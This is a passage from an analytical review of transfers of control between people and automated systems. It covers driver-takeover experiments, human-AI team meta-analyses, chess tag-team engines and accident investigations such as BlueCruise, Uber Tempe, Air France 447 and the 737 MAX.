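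As a first check, Liang and colleagues compared their rule with the fixed seven seconds and found that its average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13% smaller. This is a weak test. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might also have done better, without predicting anything. The preferences also came from the same experiment that produced the rule, and no driver tried an adaptive budget. A fair trial would give some drivers an adaptive budget and others a fixed one of the same average length.

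An adaptive time budget, like any other, depends on early detection. Liang and colleagues accept that their approach does not suit sudden events, such as another car cutting in, when the system has to warn the driver or act at once.

### Modelling the first seconds after a takeover

More warning cannot help a driver who has already taken over and is about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues want the car to predict such mistakes early enough to step in. They use bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and attention. Their model is a simulated driver with three human limitations.

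The first is that the simulated driver misjudges distances, and misjudges them more the farther away a vehicle is. The typical size of the error at distance *r* is

σ(*r*) = the smaller of √(σ₀² + (*kr*)²) and σ_max

Here σ₀ is the error at close range, σ_max is its upper limit, and *k* sets how fast the error grows with distance, so that it reaches the limit at 150 metres. For example, if the error is one metre at close range and at most five metres, it is about 2.6 metres for a car 75 metres away.

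The model also penalizes the simulated driver for looming objects, which grow rapidly in the field of view. It subtracts *c* × tanh(1/τ) from the driver's reward, where τ is the estimated time until the object arrives and *c* is the driver's sensitivity. Tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so the penalty is far larger for an object about to hit than for one still a long way off. The last limitation is a delay of up to two seconds between deciding on an action and carrying it out.

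Sun and colleagues trained the simulated driver by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The simulated driver first practised without these limitations, then with many settings for them. To follow a real driver, the system keeps 20 candidate sets of settings. It replays the last half-second with each set, gives more weight to the sets that best match what the driver did, and then predicts the next three seconds. It repeats this continually, so its estimate can change when a driver becomes slower or misjudges the traffic.

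The researchers tested the system on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. They compared it with a calculation that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and direction, and with a simulated driver that has no human limitations. The table shows how often each predicted the collision in time.

| Warning before the collision | With human limitations | Constant speed and direction | Without human limitations |
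|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| At least 1 second | 80.5% | 19.5% | 12.0% |
| At least 2 seconds | 58.5% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

In the crash described earlier, the system predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened. That is too little time for a conversation with the driver, but it might be enough for the car to brake or resist the lane change.

However, all 200 takeovers ended in a crash, so the test could not measure false alarms. A device that sounded continuously would have scored 100% in every row. To find out whether the system is useful, the researchers would also have to run it on the takeovers that ended safely, which were the majority. They also did not compare it with a simulated driver whose limitations stay fixed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from following each driver's changing state and how much comes from assuming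 that drivers have human limitations.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether their settings reflect something real in the driver. They compared the periods when the system inferred that a driver was judging distances unusually badly with the driver's eye movements. On average, more than three-quarters of these periods overlapped with a period of abnormal eye movements. But the researchers counted any overlap as a match, however short, and their definition of abnormal covered at least a third of the recording, so many matches could have occurred by chance. About half of the periods of abnormal eye movements had no counterpart in the model.

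### What simulators cannot show

Participants in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them. Azimi and colleagues expect drivers on real roads to behave more variably, because of emotion and what is at stake. Fear might make a driver react faster, freeze or brake too hard, and a simulator cannot show which of these reactions is most common.

Crash rates in simulators also depend heavily on how researchers design the emergency. None of the roughly 500 takeovers in Liang and colleagues' experiment ended in an accident. Sun and colleagues had about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%, a count inferred from their statement that the 200 collisions they tested were 57.3% of the total. Their drivers were young, sometimes had only four seconds to respond, and had to move into a lane of slower traffic. Simulators are better suited to comparing conditions within one experiment, such as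 light and heavy traffic, and neither figure is an estimate of how often takeovers fail on the road.

Takeovers also come far more often in an experiment than in ordinary driving. In the Delft experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Sun and colleagues gave each driver 32 takeovers in four 20-minute blocks, one every two and a half minutes. Drivers in such experiments have little time to become drowsy, and they get plenty of practice. They rarely have to watch the automation long enough to reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

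A car owner may go for months without an urgent takeover and learn from every uneventful trip to trust the system. The owner would then be less prepared to take over than any participant in these experiments. But someone who uses the same car every day also learns how it behaves, and may recognise where it performs poorly. Only records of everyday use can show which effect is stronger, because a two-hour session is too short.

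Unannounced takeovers are the hardest to study. All three recent experiments announced every takeover, but a driver supervising a Level 2 system must also notice when it fails without warning. Some researchers have simulated such failures, but participants who come to a laboratory to test an automated car already suspect that something will go wrong, and after the first failure they know it. Only the first failure comes close to a real surprise, so an experiment with 40 drivers yields just 40 useful observations, however many takeovers each driver completes.

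## Experiments on teams whose members differ in skill

The driving experiments varied the traffic, the warning and the driver's other task, but the gap in ability between driver and car stayed roughly the same. Other researchers have compared teams in which the human is the stronger partner with teams in which the machine is. Most of them measured joint accuracy, meaning how often the team reaches the right answer, which is different from transferring authority safely. A car may drive well for 10,000 kilometres and still hand over control badly, and a doctor and a diagnostic program may be accurate together without either ever taking over a half-finished task from the other.

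### Teams compared with their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together, so the researchers could compare every team with whichever member did better alone.

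On the measures the experimenters chose, teams of a person and an AI did better on average than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

The result depended strongly on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. In one experiment in their sample, the AI was equally accurate at two tasks and only the people's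 skill differed:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Some arithmetic shows why it is hard to help a strong machine. A review is either fake or genuine, so rejecting the AI's answer helps only if the AI was wrong:

change in accuracy = share of answers rejected × (2 × share of rejections that are right − 1)

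Suppose, for illustration, that people rejected 20% of the AI's answers about reviews. Accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so 40% of those rejections must have been correct. Only 27% of random rejections would be correct, so these people would have had some skill at finding the AI's mistakes but still made the team worse. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person's rejections must be correct ten times as often as random ones to avoid lowering accuracy. Learning to defer avoids part of this problem by letting the machine choose which cases the person decides.

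A wider gap in the machine's favour should therefore leave the person less to contribute, unless the person knows something the machine does not. The meta-analysis is consistent with this but does not test it directly, because it sorts experiments by which partner was stronger, not by how much. It also leaves out the tasks that most clearly need a team, which are those that one partner cannot do alone. An example is the hose task in the robotics contest, where the robot could not recognise the hose.

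Average accuracy can also mislead because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, a person who lowers it slightly may be worth keeping if they catch rare and very serious errors. The benchmark also tends to be a little too high because it is the higher of two imperfectly measured scores, and this makes the teams look slightly worse than they are.

Results also varied with the type of task. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose among set options (*g* = −0.27). They may have done better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this average comes from only 34 results and chance could explain it. In the only three experiments that gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, teams did better on average than either partner alone, but three experiments are far too few to establish that dividing the task helps.

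### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI systems in that analysis did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers left out eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

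The newer analysis casts doubt on one finding from 2024, that explaining the AI's advice made no measurable difference. In the newer studies, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Teams that divided the work also did better, which supports the tentative result from the three earlier experiments. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as ideas for future experiments.

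They also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a strong partner can greatly raise a weak one's score and still do better alone. Comparing teams with people alone cannot show whether teams still beat both members when the human is stronger.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include the AI working alone, so about nine in ten can't show whether the person improved on the machine. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably contains little evidence on the most recent models.

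### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People may also try less hard when their partner is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a simple model of a recruiter who can either accept an AI's advice or check the candidate, which takes effort *C* but guarantees the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile only if, given the AI's advice, the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the AI's advice makes a candidate 75% likely to be good, the recruiter checks and decides correctly. If a better AI raises this to 85%, the recruiter accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time. A more accurate AI can therefore make the pair less accurate, until the AI is so accurate that checking no longer matters.

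Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job that required maths. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, with an AI that was right 75% or 85% of the time, or with one that was always right. Those with an AI knew how good it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on the rest. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without one plus the AI's estimated effect.

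| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed its advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They were only one percentage point more accurate, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.52). They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined accuracy with confidence, but only at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06).

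Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% AI would have done far better alone. Collins also points out that one group of recruiters read that their AI had performed "very well" and the other group read just "well", so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

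The published averages also fit poorly with the idea that recruiters inattentively accepted whatever the AI recommended. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations. To end up at 74% accuracy, they must have caught roughly 8 mistakes and rejected roughly 18 correct recommendations. They would have scored 85% by accepting everything. Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected 15 of every 100 recommendations, all of them correct. The experiment gives good evidence that people spend less time when their AI is better, but the teams lost accuracy by overruling good advice, perhaps carelessly.

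For a driver, the result about time may matter more than the result about accuracy. A recruiter who has paid too little attention can go back to the application, but a driver has only the time budget in which to respond. An hour's work cannot show whether people lose skill after relying on AI for months. Records of clinicians at work are better evidence for that.

### Updates that break a user's sense of when to trust

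A person who works with a machine for long enough learns where it makes mistakes, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

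To measure the effect, the researchers asked paid online workers to play a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead pass the object to a calculator that was always right, but they earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answer would break even on average (80 × 4 = 20 × 16). Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

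After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Teams did better when the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin still failed on small blue squares but no longer on other blue ones. When it introduced mistakes in new places, teams did worse than those that had received no update.

A worker who has learned Marvin's habits perfectly accepts 80 answers in every 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of Marvin's mistakes after the update fall among those 80. A worker who carries on as before then accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents, a drop of 94%, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen by five points.

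Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score to detect such updates in advance:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid debts and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Few commercial updates involve 25 times as much data, so typical updates may be more compatible than these.

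As a remedy, the researchers add a second term to the quantity that training tries to make small:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger *λ* penalises new mistakes more heavily. Raising it at first made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as compatibility approached 100%. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, since different people rely on a system for different things. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of 12.7%, though the improvement varied widely between users.

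Unlike in most real work, the right answers in the game were random, so workers could learn about Marvin but never about the task. A doctor might notice from a patient's condition that the new program was wrong. A driver whose car receives new software overnight is worse off, because the first sign of a new weakness may be that the car does not slow down for a bend it handled well last week.

### Leaving a position that a weaker partner can play

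Each application or object in these experiments was a new case, separate from the ones before it. In a transfer of authority, however, the partner who takes over inherits the situation the other has created. Researchers can use chess to study this under controlled conditions.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired Leela, a chess engine that plays better than any human, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. They mostly used a version of Maia that plays at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. In their "stochastic tag team" games, each side has one strong and one weak player. A coin toss before every move decides which of the two makes it, and they cannot consult each other. When the strong engine moves, it is not yet decided which partner will make the team's next move.

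In an invented example, the strong engine can choose between two moves. A brilliant sacrifice gives its side an 80% chance of winning if the weak partner finds the one correct follow-up, but the partner finds it only one time in five, and otherwise the chance drops to 30%. A solid developing move gives a 70% chance, and most follow-ups are good enough that the weak partner lowers it by only 4 percentage points on average.

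| | If the engine moves next | If the weak partner moves next | Average with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 80% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40% | 60% |
| Solid move | 70% | 66% | 68% |

An ordinary engine chooses the sacrifice because it calculates as if it will play every later move itself. The sacrifice and the solid move are equally good when a weak partner has a 28% chance of moving next, and the solid move is better when the chance is higher.

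Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the weak partner into account. The "tree" engine looks ahead using Maia's predictions of which moves will be played. The "expector" considers who might make the next two moves, one for each side, and picks the move with the best average result. The "attuned" engine is a copy of Leela retrained on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

The researchers also tried "hand and brain" chess, in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move for a piece of that type. The table gives the percentage of games won plus half the percentage drawn, so 50% means the two sides are equal. In the team games, the opponent was always Leela paired with Maia.

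| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela, tag-team versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | About 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | About 56% | 12.5% |

All three engines lose badly to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both have a weak partner. Weakness alone does not explain their success, because Maia scored only 7.5% when it took the strong player's place in the tag team. The expector's own moves lowered its side's winning chance by an average of 1.37 points, 0.21 more than Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, 0.84 less than those of Leela's partner.

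Some of that gain came from the traps the expector set for the weak player on the other side, which raised the losses of Leela's partner. When the researchers changed the expector so that it only helped its own partner, its score fell to 57%. When it only set traps, it scored 62.5%. The tree engine's 60% in hand and brain is also a poor measure of help, because its choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse. A car has no opponent to trap, so 57% is the best available estimate of what an engine gains by leaving its partner better positions. That is a modest but clear improvement on 50%, with a standard error of about one point.

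An engine adapted to the wrong partner can do worse than one that hasn't adapted at all. The tree engine built for the weak Maia scored 41.5% when its partner was a stronger Maia. The expector scored 44% with a partner that was as strong as the weak Maia but had a different style of play. Hamade and colleagues then paired the expector with partners trained to imitate 23 individual players, while it relied on a general model of players with similar ratings. It clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23, though by a smaller margin, and the other five results were inconclusive.

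### From the chessboard to the road

Hamade and colleagues liken the tag team to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over control at any moment, but they claim to have shown the effect only in chess. Every weak partner in their experiments was a program. A human partner might learn to recognise the engine's plans, or become nervous after a surprising move.

The coin toss also makes transfers far more frequent than they are on the road. In the invented example, the solid move is worthwhile only if the partner has at least a 28% chance of moving next. A car that hands over control once in a thousand kilometres would gain almost nothing on average from driving as though its driver might take over at any second. It would need advance notice of a transfer, which it has only in a planned takeover. The car might then slow down, leave more room and change lanes before asking the driver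 to take over, as its equivalent of the solid move.

A car would also need to model its driver as well as Maia models amateur chess players. The simulated driver built by Sun and colleagues could be a starting point, but the chess results suggest that it would be risky to model an average driver instead of the one at the wheel.

The chess experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because Maia differs from Leela only in skill. It can see the whole board as well as Leela can, and it has no deadline. A driver who looks up from a book also has to find out where the other cars are. The crew in the earlier example of ice on an aircraft's wing faces both difficulties. The chess experiments also show that a machine can leave its partner in a position the partner cannot handle, even when nothing is hidden and nothing has failed.

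### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Unlike chess partners, members of most real teams can talk to each other. Researchers including Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and Nancy Cooke have studied simulated drone crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes one such experiment, by Myers and colleagues, in which crews communicated by text for about six and a half hours. Some crews had three novices. Others had two novices and a pilot that was either a human expert or a "synthetic teammate", a computer model of human thinking.

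Including crews with an expert pilot makes this a better design than a simple comparison of people with machines, because those crews also have members of very different skill. If they cope well with a surprise and crews with a synthetic pilot do not, the difference in skill cannot be the whole explanation.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that covers this research, reports that crews with a synthetic member scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness, which concerns how a team deals with unexpected obstacles together. The review attributes this to synthetic members that did not anticipate their teammates' needs, especially when something unexpected happened. Mixed crews also found it harder to reorganise when they faced a new kind of problem, and the review suggests they have a rigidity that all-human crews lack.

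This matters for transfers because a failure often changes what teammates need from each other. If the drone's camera display fails, the photographer may depend on the pilot for information that the pilot never had to pass on before. A human pilot might offer it unasked, but with a synthetic pilot that only answers requests, the photographer has to work out what is missing and ask for it at the busiest moment of the flight.

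The synthetic pilot in the experiment by Myers and colleagues was a cognitive model built for one task, and today's language models would understand crewmates' messages far better. That might remove some of the difficulty, since wording messages carefully leaves a crew less time for other work. But a machine that understands a question might still fail to foresee that someone will need to ask it. An experiment would have to test the two abilities separately, with failures that neither the crew nor the machine had practised.

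## Accident investigations: transfers that failed

Accident investigators work from data recorders, wreckage and interviews. Their best reports reconstruct the last moments almost second by second, including what the machine had detected and what the people believed. Each of the six cases here shows one way a transfer can fail, similar to those listed in hazard analysis. In two of them, the loss of a drone and a collision at sea, control moved from one human-operated console to another. None of the older machines learned from its users or adjusted to them, so several of these cases involve teams only in a loose sense.

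### No request: two Ford crashes, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, provided they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

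The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, when a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The road was straight and lit, and an approaching driver could see the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and the car alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the final five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each. His glances at the road in that time lasted 0.4, 0.4 and finally 0.2 seconds. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

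Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring system rated him as attentive. Ford had defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Both alerts were about where he was looking, and neither warned of anything ahead. It is unknown whether the car had detected the Honda, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data about the crash.

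The second crash, which is better documented, happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Hyundai was stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane, and a Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 26 | An alert to the driver for looking away from the road |
| 5 to 0 | The driver's gaze on the windscreen, rated attentive with high confidence |
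| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, at the lowest level of confidence |
| 0.2 to 0 | A request for a collision warning, which may never have reached the driver |

A photograph from the monitoring camera shows the driver facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and found that the system recorded a look at the phone as a look at the windscreen. The driver had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

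The car's failure to brake followed partly from a design choice. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Ford therefore designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for stationary vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking still works at these speeds, but only if the radar and camera together reach the highest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The driver was thus the main protection against hitting a stopped car in those conditions, when it was hardest to see.

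In San Antonio, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position, which may have been the fault of its own heavily intoxicated driver. In Philadelphia, the probable cause combined alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, with distraction, overreliance and misuse of the system. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. The board asked Ford to make the monitoring system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a phone from the view ahead. It also wanted BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on, and asked regulators to set standards for driver monitoring.

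Ford's spokesperson replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor, according to WardsAuto, a trade publication. The claim about alcohol needs qualifying, because police in San Antonio found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. Investigators found no mechanical fault in either car, which largely supports the claim about defects, although the missing recording in San Antonio remains unexplained. They criticised the design instead. In the Moscow accident, too, the thrust reversers worked as their designers intended.

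A takeover request could not have saved anyone in Philadelphia, because the car first detected the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before hitting it. Better detection could have helped without involving the driver. The NTSB calculates that if emergency braking had started 146 feet from the Honda in San Antonio, the impact speed would have fallen from 74 to about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower. The Ford would have covered those 146 feet in about 1.3 seconds, which is too little time for a distracted driver to respond but enough for automatic braking to slow the car.

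### A request too late: Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, even though it had detected her. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
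| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software finds a bicycle fully in the lane, can no longer steer around it, and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert |
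| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg, but its software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers also had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber designed the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency. But the system did not alert her until the delay was over, which left her a fifth of a second to respond. She had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. By a rough calculation, the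 impact speed would have been about 17 mph instead of 39 if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the delay began.

In effect, the operator and the car were each other's backup. The operator could relax because the car nearly always detected what was ahead, while the designers expected the operator to watch the road and so could limit the car's automatic braking. Uber had made this worse a few months earlier by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one.

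The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It recommended that Uber complete a proper safety management system, and that federal and state authorities require companies to submit safety plans before testing cars on public roads.

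### Control returned in a degraded state: Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 as it crossed the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

At 2:10:05, Universal Time, the airspeed readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes earlier. One of the two co-pilots announced that he had the controls, then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. The captain returned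 about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

The original fault, incorrect airspeed displays, lasted about a minute at most. An aircraft in steady cruise would have been safe if the crew had left its pitch and power roughly as they were. The crew took over an aircraft that was flying normally, but they had less information and less protection than usual, and within a minute the aircraft was stalling.

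The aircraft's computers disconnected the autopilot because they had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. They showed the crew many consequences of this disagreement but no message that plainly identified it as the cause. The stall warning was also misleading. The software treated the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

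Control also passed unclearly between the two co-pilots. At one point, one took over the controls without a proper announcement, and the other took them back almost at once without a word. The two sidesticks do not move together, so neither man could feel what the other was doing.

Bainbridge had argued that people who take over from automation need more skill than usual and get less practice. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it responds more sensitively than near the ground. The BEA recommended such training, including practice at recognising and recovering from a stall. It also asked regulators to consider a direct display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, and to review the logic of the stall warning.

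### Settings that differed: the Nogales drone, 2006

Before dawn on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border near Nogales, Arizona, for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the NTSB, the pilot's console froze, and he moved control to the camera operator's console.

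Both consoles had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply on the pilot's console and the camera's iris on the other. When the second console became the pilot's console, its lever was already in the position that cut off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot had not followed a checklist that required matching the controls on both consoles before switching.

An unintended command shut off the drone's engine. The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but did not work out why. He then cut the radio link, expecting the drone to follow its programme for lost communications, which would make it climb and fly a set route until somebody regained contact. This was a sensible fallback for most problems, but the drone could not climb without its engine. To save its battery, it also shut down electrical equipment, including the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its position.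 It crashed without injuring anyone.

The NTSB named two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, and the instructor who should have been with him was absent. He needed an instructor because he was not yet fully approved to fly this type of drone. The NTSB also criticised the agency for tolerating repeated console failures. Its 22 recommendations included changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, make an engine failure obvious to the pilot, and allow a restart after the loss of the radio link. A checklist is least reliable just after a console has frozen, when the pilot has a reason to skip it. Software could have blocked the transfer until the levers matched, which would have protected even a pilot in a hurry.

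### Mistaken belief about control: USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before sunrise on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore in a crowded shipping lane. One sailor was controlling both steering and speed from a touchscreen console. At about 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that the sailor was having difficulty and ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over speed control.

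According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the crew transferred the steering to the second console as well, without realising it. The first sailor found that the ship no longer responded and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but from the neighbouring console, where nobody knew they had control of it. The transfer had also centred the rudder. Until then, the first sailor had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left.

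The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the second sailor slowed only one of them at first, which made the ship turn left faster. It crossed the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and the two collided at about 5:24, some three minutes after steering control had moved. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The crew had the information they needed, because screens on the bridge showed which console had control of the steering. But they thought the steering had broken, so they had little reason to check which console had control. Each thing they tried was a reasonable response to a mechanical failure.

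The ship was using a backup mode that let one console take control from another unilaterally. The normal mode would have required confirmation at both consoles. The NTSB listed the use of the backup mode as a contributing factor and recommended that such ships use the normal mode except in an emergency. It gave the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also asked the Navy to apply established design standards to its controls and to improve its instructions for transferring steering and thrust. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which let a sailor see and feel whether both propellers have the same setting.

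### Both acting at once: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, the pilots were flying by hand while software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had added this software, MCAS, to make the new aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. It tilted the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, and in both accidents that sensor's readings were wrong. Each activation could last about nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

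The Lion Air captain counteracted the software more than 20 times, according to Indonesia's investigators. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and within about a minute the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain's constant corrections had kept the faulty aircraft in the air, and the first officer did not sustain them. The transfer of control between the two pilots therefore failed, as did the sharing of control between pilot and software.

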